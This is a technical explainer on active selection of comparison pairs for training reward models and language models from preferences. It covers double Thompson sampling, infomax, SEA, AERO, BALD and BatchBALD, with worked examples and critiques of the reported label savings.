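|---|---|---|
| Random selection | The language model only | Two different answers at random |
| Boltzmann exploration | One reward network | At random, with higher-scoring answers more likely |
| Infomax | Ten-head ensemble | The pair whose preference probability varies most |
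| Double Thompson sampling | Ten-head ensemble | The top answers of two randomly drawn heads |

Infomax draws M epistemic indices, calculates the preference probability of every pair under each one, and chooses the pair with the largest sample variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y,y') = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(P_m-\bar P\big)^2, \qquad P_m=\sigma\big(r(x,y\mid z_m)-r(x,y'\mid z_m)\big)$$

where P̄ is the average of the M probabilities. The published pseudocode divides one raw reward by the sum of two, which would not give a valid probability when rewards are negative. The loss function in the same paper uses exponentials of the rewards, so the sigmoid is presumably what the pseudocode should contain.

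Boltzmann exploration makes no use of uncertainty. It draws two answers without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

$$e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

The temperature τ sets how strongly the rule favours high rewards. At a very high temperature, the rule picks answers uniformly at random. Near zero, it picks the two answers with the highest predicted rewards.

### A worked example with four answers

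The differences between the rules show up with three ensemble members and four answers:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.53 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.47 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| D | −3.0 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −1.03 |

Members 1 and 3 rank A first, and member 2 ranks B first. Double Thompson sampling therefore compares A with B, except in roughly three cases in a million where all 30 redraws select A again.

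Infomax looks at how much the members disagree about each pair. The three pairs with the highest variance are:

| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.069 |
| A against D | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.065 |
| A against B | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.054 |

Infomax compares C with D, although no member ranks either first. It chooses this pair only because the members disagree strongly about how bad D is.

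The value of infomax's label on C and D depends on what it reveals about the other answers. Suppose the three members are the only possible reward functions and are equally likely at first, and each label updates their weights by Bayes' rule. Picking the answer with the highest average reward then earns 1.53 before any label. The expected reward rises to 1.66 after a label on A and B, and to 1.69 after a label on C and D. Infomax does slightly better here because member 2 is the only one that scores D above C and the only one that ranks B first, so a win for D is strong evidence that B is the best answer.

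The label on C and D is wasted if the doubts about D have nothing to do with A and B. For example, D may contain a claim that the model cannot judge, while A and B differ only in tone. Infomax scores a pair only by how much the members disagree about it, whether or not those doubts are related to A and B. Double Thompson sampling compares answers that could be the best, but it can miss a less direct comparison that would be more informative.

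Boltzmann exploration would also choose A and B at a low temperature if it used the averages in the table. Adding a fifth answer, E, with rewards of 3.0, −1.0 and −1.0 makes the two rules choose differently. E averages only 0.33, but member 1 ranks it first, so double Thompson sampling includes it in two thirds of its comparisons. At a temperature of 0.1, Boltzmann exploration gives E about six millionths of the weight it gives A, so E would almost never receive a label that could correct its low average.

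### The experiment with Gemini models

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested the four rules in the labelling loop described earlier, using prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, with 100 Gemini Nano candidates per prompt and 32 comparisons per round. The simulated labeller was built on Gemini Pro and trained on human judgements. It agreed with about 75% of the human labels on comparisons outside its training data.

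Each rule's win rate is the average probability, over 2,048 new prompts, that the simulator prefers the reward model's top candidate to an ordinary Gemini Nano answer. The results are averages over five runs with different random seeds.

They tuned the settings for each rule. Infomax benefited from more training steps per round, while the other rules began to overfit beyond a certain number. For Boltzmann exploration, they tried temperatures from 0.0001 to 1,000, and low ones worked best. A variant that always included the answer with the highest predicted reward was no better. Boltzmann exploration did at least as well as every other rule that they tried with a single reward network, so it is a reasonably strong test of what active selection can do without uncertainty estimates.

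All three active rules learned faster than random selection and reached higher win rates. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, which performed best overall. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that infomax gathers information whether or not it helps to find good answers. The four-answer example offers a possible reason for its early success. At first, a label on two poor answers may teach the model something that also applies to good answers. Once the model has learned those general lessons, the remaining disagreement may concern details of answers it would never choose.

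Infomax and double Thompson sampling use the same type of ensemble, so the gap between them is good evidence that the selection rule matters. The comparison with Boltzmann exploration is less direct because it changes both the rule and the reward model. But the two reward models predicted individual labels about equally well, so more accurate predictions are unlikely to explain the gap between Boltzmann exploration and double Thompson sampling.

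In this setting, double Thompson sampling also improved as the ensemble of small heads grew, but the gains levelled off at around ten heads.

### How much the experiment saved

In the main result, double Thompson sampling needed roughly 3,000 labels to reach the win rate that random selection reached with 30,000. The advantage appeared to grow at higher win rates. Dwaracherla and colleagues speculate that it could reach several orders of magnitude with billions of labels, though they say the plots are not conclusive. Their data stop at tens of thousands of labels, so this extrapolation has little support.

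The number of labels saved depends heavily on the chosen win rate. All the learning curves levelled off, and on a nearly flat curve a small improvement takes many more labels, so a modest gap in win rate can mean a tenfold gap in labels. Developers benefit from that saving only if they need the last small improvement in win rate.

The training set-up may also have increased the saving. The reward model trained on a store that held up to 3,200 comparisons, enough for all of the roughly 3,000 labels that double Thompson sampling needed for the main result. By the time random selection had collected 30,000 labels, nearly 90% of them were no longer in the store. The dropped labels still had some effect on the network's weights, but random selection might have needed fewer labels if the store had kept them all.

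Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute the levelling off to the reward model's limited capacity. In a separate test, making the single network's hidden layers up to 16 times wider brought no substantial improvement. This suggests that the frozen embedding may be limiting performance, and they expect training the language model underneath the heads to improve it.

### Recovering from a wrong estimate

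To show why uncertainty helps, Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked the predictions for one prompt and two answers, the one that double Thompson sampling eventually settled on and the one that Boltzmann exploration chose. The simulator picked the first answer 57.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of only about 0.3.

During training, the ensemble's average prediction sometimes put the better answer's chance of winning below 50%. But the upper end of its interval, two standard deviations above the average, stayed above 50%, so the ensemble was still uncertain which answer was better. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble correctly predicted that the better answer was more likely to win, while the single network used by Boltzmann exploration still predicted the opposite.

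Disagreement between heads affects which labels the learner collects. If some heads rank one answer first and others rank another first, double Thompson sampling keeps comparing the two. The labels then support the heads that are right, and training moves the others towards them. Boltzmann exploration at a low temperature rarely compares answers that the network underestimates, so it collects few labels that could correct those estimates.

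Labels on other prompts must have corrected the ensemble's prediction in this case, because the prompt came from the evaluation set and neither learner received a label on this pair. This is also a single example, and the two answers were of similar quality. It illustrates how uncertainty can help a learner recover but does not show how often this happens. The win rates are better evidence that double Thompson sampling helps overall.

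### Limits of the experiment

The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the final answers, so a reward model that learned the simulator's mistakes would gain a higher win rate even if people disliked the answers it chose. People may also be inconsistent in ways the simulator's Bradley–Terry formula cannot describe, and a rule that selects for disagreement could then use up labels on those inconsistencies. The simulator's preferences are at least more complex than the learner can easily represent, because Gemini Pro is the larger model.

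Simulated labels also made each rule cheap to tune. A project with human labellers would have to pay for every trial run or use settings tuned in simulation, which might not work best with human labellers.

The experiment trained the reward model but not the language model. Gemini Nano generated all the candidates, and the reward model was used only to choose among them, so the method could not produce an answer that Gemini Nano was very unlikely to generate. In ordinary RLHF, training changes the language model and thus the kinds of answer that the reward model has to score. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Google DeepMind team, trains both models as labels arrive, but again uses simulated labels.

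The prompts also called for a single answer. In a longer conversation, a reply can be valuable because it improves later exchanges, for example by asking a useful question. Dwaracherla and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Top-two posterior sampling and its guarantee

In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025, presented at AISTATS 2026), Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues study sequences of actions and prove a guarantee for a related method. A labeller compares two trajectories, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, such as whole conversations. The learner is not given the rewards or a model of how its actions change the situation. The goal is to find the best policy by the end, with no penalty for poor trajectories along the way.

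The method, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), starts with a fixed set of labelled comparisons and then collects more:

1. Use the existing comparisons to form a posterior over the rewards and over how actions change the situation.
2. Draw two complete models of the task from this posterior.
3. Calculate the best policy for each model, and run both policies once.
4. Ask the labeller which of the two trajectories is better, update the posterior and return to step 2.

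When the labels run out, the learner outputs the best policy for the most probable model. PSPL is inspired by top-two Thompson sampling, a method for identifying the best action, but it does not redraw when both models give the same policy. The two trajectories can still differ by chance in that case.

PSPL also accounts for how reliable the labeller is. It needs values for two parameters, one for how well the labeller knows the true rewards and one for how consistently the labeller picks the trajectory that seems better. In tests on simulated tasks, losses were lower when the labeller was more reliable or the initial dataset was larger.

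The guarantee concerns simple regret, the expected reward that the final policy gives up compared with the best one. With S possible situations, A actions, H steps per trajectory and T new comparisons, it states that with high probability

$$\text{Simple regret} \le \tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\,S^2AH^3}{T}}\right)$$

where δ₂ depends on the size of the initial dataset and the reliability of its labeller. As with AE-Borda and APO, halving the bound takes four times as many new labels. Agnihotri and colleagues describe this as the first Bayesian guarantee on simple regret for learning from preferences over trajectories. "Bayesian" means that the guarantee treats the true task as a draw from the learner's prior. The theorem also requires finite sets of situations and actions, a reward that is linear in known features, Bradley–Terry labels and a sufficiently reliable labeller. In addition,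 some policy must have a positive chance of reaching every situation at every step.

The initial dataset has a surprisingly strong effect in the theorem. If the labeller's error rate is at most 20%, 100 initial comparisons make √δ₂ about 0.0017, which shrinks the regret bound by a factor of about 600. The formula for δ₂ contains neither S nor A, yet 100 comparisons could cover only a tiny part of a large task. The bound may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a small initial dataset would be in practice.

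The dependence on S also makes the guarantee unusable for text. If a situation is the text so far, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion possible texts of only two tokens, and S² is then about 6 × 10¹⁸. The theorem also assumes exact draws from the posterior, which are usually infeasible.

The practical version approximates each draw by fitting a model to a random subset of the comparisons, keeping each new one with probability 0.75 and each initial one with probability 0.6. It also pulls the fit towards a random draw from the prior, much as the ensemble's penalty keeps each head near its own starting weights. Repeating the process gives a second plausible model. The theorem does not cover this approximation.

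Agnihotri and colleagues tested PSPL on two small control tasks, RiverSwim and MountainCar, where it had lower regret than two earlier methods. One of these, from *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), also selects policies by drawing from a posterior. The other used no initial data, so that comparison was uneven. PSPL also achieved higher rewards than the 2019 method on image generation, with a dataset of more than 500,000 human preferences between pictures. They did not test PSPL on text, so the evidence for double Thompson sampling with language models still comes from experiments without a matching guarantee.

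## Updating the language model while labels arrive

In the double Thompson sampling experiment, Gemini Nano wrote every candidate, and its weights never changed. Retraining the language model after each batch of labels changes which answers are available to compare. Suppose the original model writes an excellent answer to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts. A pool of 100 candidates then contains at least one excellent answer about 10% of the time. If training raises the rate to once in 20 attempts, a pool of 20 candidates contains at least one 64% of the time.

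Better candidates are harder for the reward model to judge, because it learned from comparisons between earlier answers. It may distinguish poor answers from adequate ones but not adequate answers from excellent ones. Training also moves the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects those errors. If labels keep arriving, the overrated answers enter the pool, some lose comparisons, and those losses lower the reward model's estimates.

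Updating the language model can therefore save labels even if every comparison uses two random answers from the current model, which is called passive online training. To measure what active selection adds, an experiment has to compare it with passive online training, not only with training on a fixed dataset.

### How SEA works

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, combine online training with Thompson sampling in an algorithm called SEA. Each round handles a batch of 128 prompts:

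1. The current language model writes 20 answers to each prompt.
2. SEA picks a random member of a reward ensemble and selects the answer that this member scores highest.
3. It pairs this answer with the one whose chance of beating it varies most across the ensemble.
4. The labeller judges about 70% of the pairs. For each of the others, a random ensemble member supplies the label.
5. The ensemble trains on the labeller's judgements only. The language model trains on both kinds of label.

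The ensemble has 20 small heads on a frozen language model with 0.4 billion parameters, and a penalty keeps each head near its starting weights. SEA uses only real labels for the first 1,000 samples, so that the ensemble can learn from them before its own labels affect the language model.

Thompson sampling requires finding the answer that the sampled reward function scores highest among all possible texts, which is impossible. SEA instead takes the highest-scoring of the 20 sampled answers, which Liu and colleagues call policy-guided search. The approximation improves if training makes the language model more likely to write answers that this function scores highly.

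Training only on the labeller's judgements moves the language model towards answers that are good according to the labels so far. It may then stop generating answers that only a few ensemble members score highly, even though those scores could be right. Adding labels made by individual ensemble members keeps such answers in the pool. It also gives SEA 100 training pairs from every 70 real labels. If model-made labels were as useful as real ones, this alone would reduce the number of real labels needed by a factor of about 1.4.

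### Choosing the second answer

SEA has two rules for choosing the second answer. When the labellers are also the customers, it uses double Thompson sampling, which gives them two answers that are both likely to be good. When the labellers are paid and only the final model matters, it uses the variance rule in step 3.

In the earlier example with four answers, double Thompson sampling compares A with B, while infomax compares C with D. SEA's variance rule compares A with D two thirds of the time and A with B the rest of the time. Each pair SEA chooses therefore includes a candidate for the best answer, but the other answer can be poor if the ensemble is uncertain about it.

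Liu and colleagues tested double Thompson sampling and the variance rule against a third rule, which picks the pair whose reward difference varies most across the ensemble. Double Thompson sampling gave the best answers during training, and the third rule gave the worst. When they judged the final model instead, the variance rule led to the fastest learning, followed by the third rule and then double Thompson sampling.

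This differs from the results of Dwaracherla and colleagues, where double Thompson sampling beat infomax by a wide margin. The experiments' different goals may explain why. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model only to pick the best of 100 answers, so it mainly had to rank the top few correctly. In SEA, the comparisons also train the language model. DPO raises the probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so the two updates mostly cancel out when the answers are nearly the same. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that pairs of similarly good answers lead to smaller updates.

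The third rule can also favour a pair whose label would reveal almost nothing, which infomax avoids. Suppose two members estimate the reward difference at 4 and 8 for one pair, and at −0.5 and 0.5 for another. The rule favours the first pair because its estimates vary far more, but both members already give the same answer at least a 98% chance of winning. For the second pair, the members disagree about which answer is more likely to win, and their probabilities for the same answer are 38% and 62%. The experiment may therefore understate how well a rule based on the variance of probabilities would do.

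### SEA's label savings

The main tests used the TL;DR dataset, which involves summarising Reddit posts. Liu and colleagues started from fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and allowed up to 50,000 labels. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, both to supply the labels and to evaluate the trained models. The answer with the higher reward score is always labelled as preferred, so the labels contain no random disagreement.

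Experiments compared SEA with offline training, passive online training and two other active methods. APL (Active Preference Learning) selects prompts and pairs using the language model's entropy and DPO's implicit rewards. XPO (Exploratory Preference Optimization) adds a term that favours exploration to the DPO loss.

SEA achieved the highest win rates at all three model sizes, and matched the win rate of passive online training with between a fifth and a half of the labels. It also beat passive online training when IPO or SLiC replaced the DPO loss, although the improvement was largest with DPO. APL helped considerably at 1 billion parameters but performed almost the same as passive online training at 6.9 billion. XPO gave a small improvement in the smallest model and none in the larger ones. Each result is an average over three runs.

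SEA still did best when GPT-4o-mini replaced the reward model as labeller, although the learning curves were noisier. The order of the other methods changed, so it seems to depend on the labeller. XPO finished ahead of passive online training, while APL learned quickly at first and then fell behind passive online training.

### An independent test of SEA

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) ran SEA with three more recent language models and a wider range of instructions, taken from UltraFeedback. They compared it with passive online DPO and with their own method, AERO, which uses the ensemble to decide which prompts need a real label.

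For each prompt, every member of AERO's ensemble votes for its favourite among 20 candidates. If p_j is the share of the votes that candidate j receives, the vote entropy is

$$VE(x) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

It is 0 if all 20 members agree, 0.33 if they split 18 to 2, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. In each batch, AERO sets a threshold that separates high values from low ones as clearly as possible. It sends prompts above the threshold to the labeller. For the others, it picks the pair on which the ensemble's average prediction is most confident and uses that prediction as the label.

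The Skywork reward model again supplied the labels, but the final evaluation used AlpacaEval with its adjustment for answer length, so a different model judged the answers. The table gives the win rates, with the number of real labels in brackets:

| Model | Before training | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.14 | 12.85 (64,000) | 14.23 (45,300) | 15.32 (31,500) |
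| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.06 | 8.81 (64,000) | 11.54 (45,300) | 11.71 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.71 | 40.47 (38,400) | 44.36 (27,300) | 44.39 (18,300) |

SEA again needed fewer labels than passive training. With Llama-3-8B, it reached 40.56 after 9,300 labels, about the same as online DPO after 38,400. With Qwen, it reached 13.34 after 27,300 labels, which was above online DPO's final score after 64,000. These savings, about 4-fold and 2.3-fold, fall within the range that Liu and colleagues reported. They are rough estimates, because they come from single runs compared at only three points in training.

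The result was less favourable on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult prompts. After an adjustment for length and formatting, the confidence intervals for the 8-billion-parameter models overlapped substantially, so the benchmark did not clearly distinguish AERO, online DPO and the model before training.

Saving labels also takes extra computation. For three runs with Llama-3.2-1B, SEA generated 3.84 million answers and used about 170 GPU-hours, while online DPO generated 384,000 answers and used about 67 GPU-hours. SEA used 56,100 fewer labels, so it needed between six and seven extra GPU-seconds for each label saved. This is much cheaper than paying a person to read two answers, but a larger language model would need more GPU time per label saved.

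### The Google DeepMind system

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger saving with a Gemma model of about nine billion parameters. Their system updates the reward model and the language model in small steps as labels arrive. For each batch of 64 prompts, it goes through these steps:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
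2. The reward model calculates how much the preference probability of each pair varies across an ensemble of 100 members.
3. A simulator of human feedback labels the pair with the highest variance.
4. The reward model trains on the new labels.
5. The language model trains on reward signals from the reward model.

At this rate, 20,000 labels take about 312 batches, so the language model changes hundreds of times while the labels come in.

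The reward model is an epistemic neural network. Its backbone turns the prompt and response into a vector h, and the reward under the epistemic index z is

$$r(x,y \mid z) = m_0(h) + p_z(h) + d_z(h), \qquad z = 1,\dots,100$$

The network m₀ gives the best single estimate, and setting z = 0 uses it alone. Each prior network p_z keeps its random initial weights during training, while each differential network d_z trains on the labels and can learn to cancel p_z where there is enough data. Where data is scarce, the prior networks keep the ensemble members different from one another, much as the weight penalty does in SEA and in Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble.

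The backbone also learns from the labels, unlike the frozen backbones in those two methods, so it can adapt to new kinds of answer as the language model changes. Only training m₀ updates the backbone, which stays fixed while each differential network trains. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

### Information-directed choice of pair

For each prompt, the system chooses the pair

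$$(Y_*,Y'_*) = \arg\max_{Y,Y'}\ \operatorname{Var}_Z\big[P(Y \succ Y' \mid X,Z)\big]$$

Asghari and colleagues call this information-directed exploration. It is the infomax rule that did worse than double Thompson sampling in the 2024 experiment. Unlike double Thompson sampling, it can choose two answers that no member ranks first.

In one of Asghari and colleagues' examples, the task is to classify a comment about water intake as negative or positive. In the lowest-variance pair, both responses call it positive in slightly different words. In the highest-variance pair, one response calls it positive and the other neutral. The labeller's choice in the first pair would show little more than a preference in wording, while the choice in the second would show which answer the labeller prefers.

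Three things could explain why the rule works better here than in 2024. Training makes the language model less likely to write bad answers, so the rule has fewer chances to select them for labelling. The system also chooses from 16 responses instead of 100, which makes extreme outliers rarer. And the language model learns from both low-scoring and high-scoring responses, so accurate rewards for both are useful. Asghari and colleagues did not establish which of these matters, but the results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that double Thompson sampling loses its advantage once the language model is trained.

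### The affirmative nudge

The language model learns by a variant of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method that raises or lowers the probability of a response in proportion to a signal s. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant ε to each signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. In simplified form, with learning rate η, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(s+\varepsilon)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

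If the signals for a better and a worse response are 0.30 and −0.30, a nudge of 0.05 changes them to 0.35 and −0.25. The model still learns to prefer the better response, but it moves away from the worse one less strongly.

The nudge is meant to prevent tanking, the team's term for a drop in performance that is common during RLHF. Tanking plausibly happens because lowering the probability of one response raises the probability of others, including bad ones that the reward model has never scored. The nudge slightly favours text that the model wrote.

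If the update used ordinary random samples from the current model, adding a constant to every signal would not change the average update, because the probabilities of all responses must sum to one. The constant's benefit must therefore come from something else, such as the randomness of small batches or the system's use of high- and low-scoring responses in its updates.

### The tenfold saving and the thousandfold projection

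Asghari and colleagues measured each model's win rate against a baseline policy. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their full system matched the win rate of offline RLHF trained on 200,000. The labels were simulated, as in the 2024 experiment, so it is unknown how many fewer labels the system would need with human labellers.

They also project that their system with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, which would be a thousandfold saving. This is an extrapolation. For each method, they fitted the curve

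$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

where w is the win rate after n labels. The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate reaches 50%, and b sets how quickly the remaining losses shrink.

The projection is sensitive to small errors in the fitted exponents, b₁ for their system and b₀ for offline RLHF. Setting the two curves equal shows that multiplying the system's labels by k multiplies the matching number of offline labels by k raised to the power b₁/b₀. The projection takes the system from 20,000 to 1 million labels, a factor of 50, and offline RLHF from 200,000 to 1 billion, a factor of 5,000, so b₁/b₀ must be about 2.2. If the true ratio were 2, the system with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 500 million. If it were 1.5, offline RLHF would need only about 71 million, or 71 times as many labels as the system.

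The curve also depends on both win rates continuing to rise towards 100%. They would stop short of that if there were a limit on what the language model can write, or if the baseline were already as good as possible on some prompts. All the curves in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiment levelled off within tens of thousands of labels, although their language model stayed fixed. The tenfold saving was measured, but the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation far beyond the observed data.

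### Selection or online training?

SEA's ablations provide the best evidence on how much each part contributes. Liu and colleagues built seven variants with the 1-billion-parameter model and DPO:

| Variant | Pairs | What learns | Final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | Language model | One sample |
| 2 | Active | Language model and ensemble | One sample |
| 3 (SEA) | Active | Both, with model-made labels | One sample |
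| 4 | Random | Language model and ensemble | Best of N |
| 5 | Active | Language model and ensemble | Best of N |
| 6 | Active | Both, with model-made labels | Best of N |
| 7 | Active | Ensemble only | Best of N from the original model |

Variant 3 beat variant 2, which beat variant 1. Among the best-of-N variants, 6 beat 5 and 5 beat 4. Variants 4 and 5 differ only in how they choose pairs, so active selection accounts for the improvement between them. Variant 7, which follows the approach of Dwaracherla and colleagues, trains the ensemble but not the language model. It stopped improving once the ensemble had learned all it could, because the language model's answers never got better. Variant 5 differs from it by also training the language model, so selection and online training each added an improvement that the other did not provide.

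Some of the gain from selection may come from training on better answers rather than from using uncertainty. The active variants choose one answer because an ensemble member scores it highest out of 20, while the random variants use ordinary samples. This would give the language model better answers to train on even if the ensemble's disagreement were uninformative. A single reward network that picked high-scoring answers might achieve part of the same gain, but none of the seven variants tests this.

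Singhal and colleagues ran a control that the ADPO experiments lacked. They gave real labels to a random subset of prompts, keeping the share of real labels and the rest of the method the same as in AERO. AERO had a higher average win rate at every label count over three runs, so choosing prompts by vote entropy did help. The improvement did not require especially accurate model-made labels. In a separate check, only 76.4% of them agreed with the labeller, almost the same share as in ADPO.

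Not every selection rule helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that APL gave negligible improvements over random pairs when DPO was already training on fresh answers. APL has no reward ensemble, and its advantage had also disappeared in the largest model Liu and colleagues tested.

The tenfold label saving at Google DeepMind was measured for the full system against offline RLHF, so it combines the effects of online training and the choice of pairs. Asghari and colleagues also ran an online version without the epistemic network. This improved greatly on offline RLHF, and adding information-directed exploration improved results further, but they do not give a separate label saving for each step. The second step also replaced the linear layer that outputs the reward with a larger network, so the further gain may not come only from the choice of pairs. Singhal and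 colleagues cite the system but did not run it, and Oh and colleagues tested only APL, so neither independently checked the tenfold saving.

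## Information gain and the problem of redundant batches

The online systems of Liu and colleagues and of Asghari and colleagues label one pair for each prompt in a batch, so the comparisons in a round cover many subjects. A rule that also selects the prompts doesn't guarantee this variety. If it scores every pair in a pool and labels the few hundred with the highest scores, many of those pairs may test the same thing. Information theory provides a score for single pairs, called BALD, and a measure of how much the pairs in a batch overlap.

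### The BALD score

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, look for the label that is expected to reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy. For a label with two possible outcomes, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

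This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.1 or 0.9, and zero when the outcome is certain.

Calculating the reduction directly would mean updating the model for every candidate pair and every possible label. Houlsby and colleagues avoid this by using a symmetry. The information that a label gives about the parameters equals the information that the parameters give about the label, which depends only on current predictions. For an ensemble of K members, the score is

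$$\text{BALD} = h\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}h(p_k)$$

where p_k is the probability that member k gives the first answer of winning. BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions.

The two pairs from the earlier ensemble example have very different scores:

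| | Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pair two | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The update worked out earlier for pair two gives the same answer. Four equally plausible members give 2 bits of uncertainty about which one is right. The updated weights leave 1.47 bits, so the label removed 0.53 bits.

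Plain entropy, the first term alone, gives both pairs the maximum score of 1 bit, so it has the same weakness as uncertainty sampling. Houlsby and colleagues point out that the first term would be enough if every measurement were equally noisy, because the second would then be constant. But preference labels are much noisier for near-ties than for comparisons with a large quality gap. BALD accounts for this difference in noise, as does infomax, which uses variance instead of bits.

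Like infomax, BALD gathers information whether or not it helps to find good answers. Houlsby and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the learner does not need to know in advance how people will use the model. They also derive a version that counts only information about chosen parameters and averages over the rest. Using it would require separating the parameters that matter from those that don't, which is difficult in a neural network.

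### Why the top-scoring pairs repeat one another

Suppose a reward model is unsure whether labellers want warnings in medical answers. Every pair in which only one answer contains a warning then gets a high score. If the labels arrived one at a time, the first few would resolve the uncertainty, the scores of similar pairs would fall, and the rule would select other kinds of pairs. In a batch, the scores stay fixed until all the labels arrive, as the widths do in batch APO, so the same issue can fill much of the batch. Preference pairs also overlap a lot, since ten answers to a single prompt form 45 pairs and each answer appears in nine of them.

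Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, trace the problem to adding up scores. Choosing the B pairs with the highest BALD scores maximises the sum of those scores, and the sum counts shared information more than once. Take pair two again, with a near-copy of it and a third pair on which the ensemble splits differently:

| | Members' predictions | BALD alone | Information added after pair two |
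|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of pair two | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Pair three | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

A rule that ranks pairs by their individual scores would label pair two and its near-copy, whose scores sum to 1.06 bits. Together the two labels provide only 0.74 bits, because they help to distinguish the same ensemble members. Labelling pairs two and three provides 0.81 bits, although pair three's individual score is only about half the near-copy's.

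BatchBALD scores the batch jointly:

$$\text{BatchBALD} = H(c_1,\dots,c_B)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{B}h(p_{k,i})$$

where H is the entropy of the ensemble's joint prediction for all B labels, c₁ to c_B, and p_{k,i} is member k's prediction for pair i. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, so the algorithm starts with the best single pair and repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. Kirsch and colleagues prove that this greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score. The proof uses the fact that a pair never adds more information to a larger batch than to a smaller one contained in it.

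One experiment used a set of handwritten digits with two extra copies of each image and slight noise added to every image. When images were selected in batches of ten, BALD did worse than random selection, while BatchBALD still worked well. BALD also failed to beat random selection on a harder set of letters and digits with no added copies, even in batches of five. On the original digits, in batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, and BALD needed 250.

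BatchBALD is hard to use with the batches of hundreds that are common in preference work. A batch of B comparisons has 2^B possible sets of labels, so Kirsch and colleagues calculated the joint entropy exactly for about the first four items and estimated it from random samples after that, which adds noise. The size of the ensemble also limits the joint score, because labels cannot provide more than log₂ K bits about which of K members is right, or 3.3 bits for ten members. Seven pairs like pair two would exceed this limit if their scores added up. Once a batch is close to the limit, the joint score hardly distinguishes between the remaining candidates.

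### How BAL-PM spreads the batch

Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling), does not calculate the overlap between labels. It combines BALD with a separate term that favours a wide range of prompts. It fills a batch as follows:

1. Represent each prompt by its features in the language model, so that similar prompts are close together.
2. Use the ensemble to calculate an epistemic score U for each prompt with its two answers.
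3. For each candidate, estimate the entropy H of the set of selected prompts with the new prompt included.
4. Select the item with the highest combined score, U + βH.
5. Add its prompt to the selected set, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the batch is full.

The entropy H in step 3 measures how widely the selected prompts are spread over the feature space, not how uncertain their labels are. Melo and colleagues estimate it from the distances between neighbouring prompts. A prompt in a thinly covered region raises H more than one next to several already selected prompts. The calculation doesn't use labels, so the algorithm can update H after each choice within a batch.

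The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. When β is zero, BAL-PM simply picks the comparisons with the highest epistemic scores, which gives redundant batches. When β is very large, it spreads labels over the subjects in the pool, and the epistemic scores have little effect. Both terms change as labels accumulate, so a value of β that suits the early batches may not suit later ones.

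*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) argues against this kind of constant. Heuristics that add diversity or randomness to a batch have settings that depend on the dataset, and a project that collects its labels only once cannot try several values. Earlier work recommended a default for one such heuristic, which adds random noise to the scores before taking the highest, but the default did not work well in every experiment in the 2025 paper.

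Spreading out prompts also avoids repetition only indirectly. A question about cooking and one about tax law are far apart in the feature space, but the comparisons for both may test whether labellers prefer longer answers. Two comparisons on a single prompt can test different things, such as accuracy and tone, but the entropy term does not distinguish them because they share a prompt.

Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. They compared it with random selection, ordinary BALD, and versions of BALD that add randomness to make the batch more varied. BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection and did better than the randomised versions of BALD. Because the labels came from people, the saving does not depend on simulated labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

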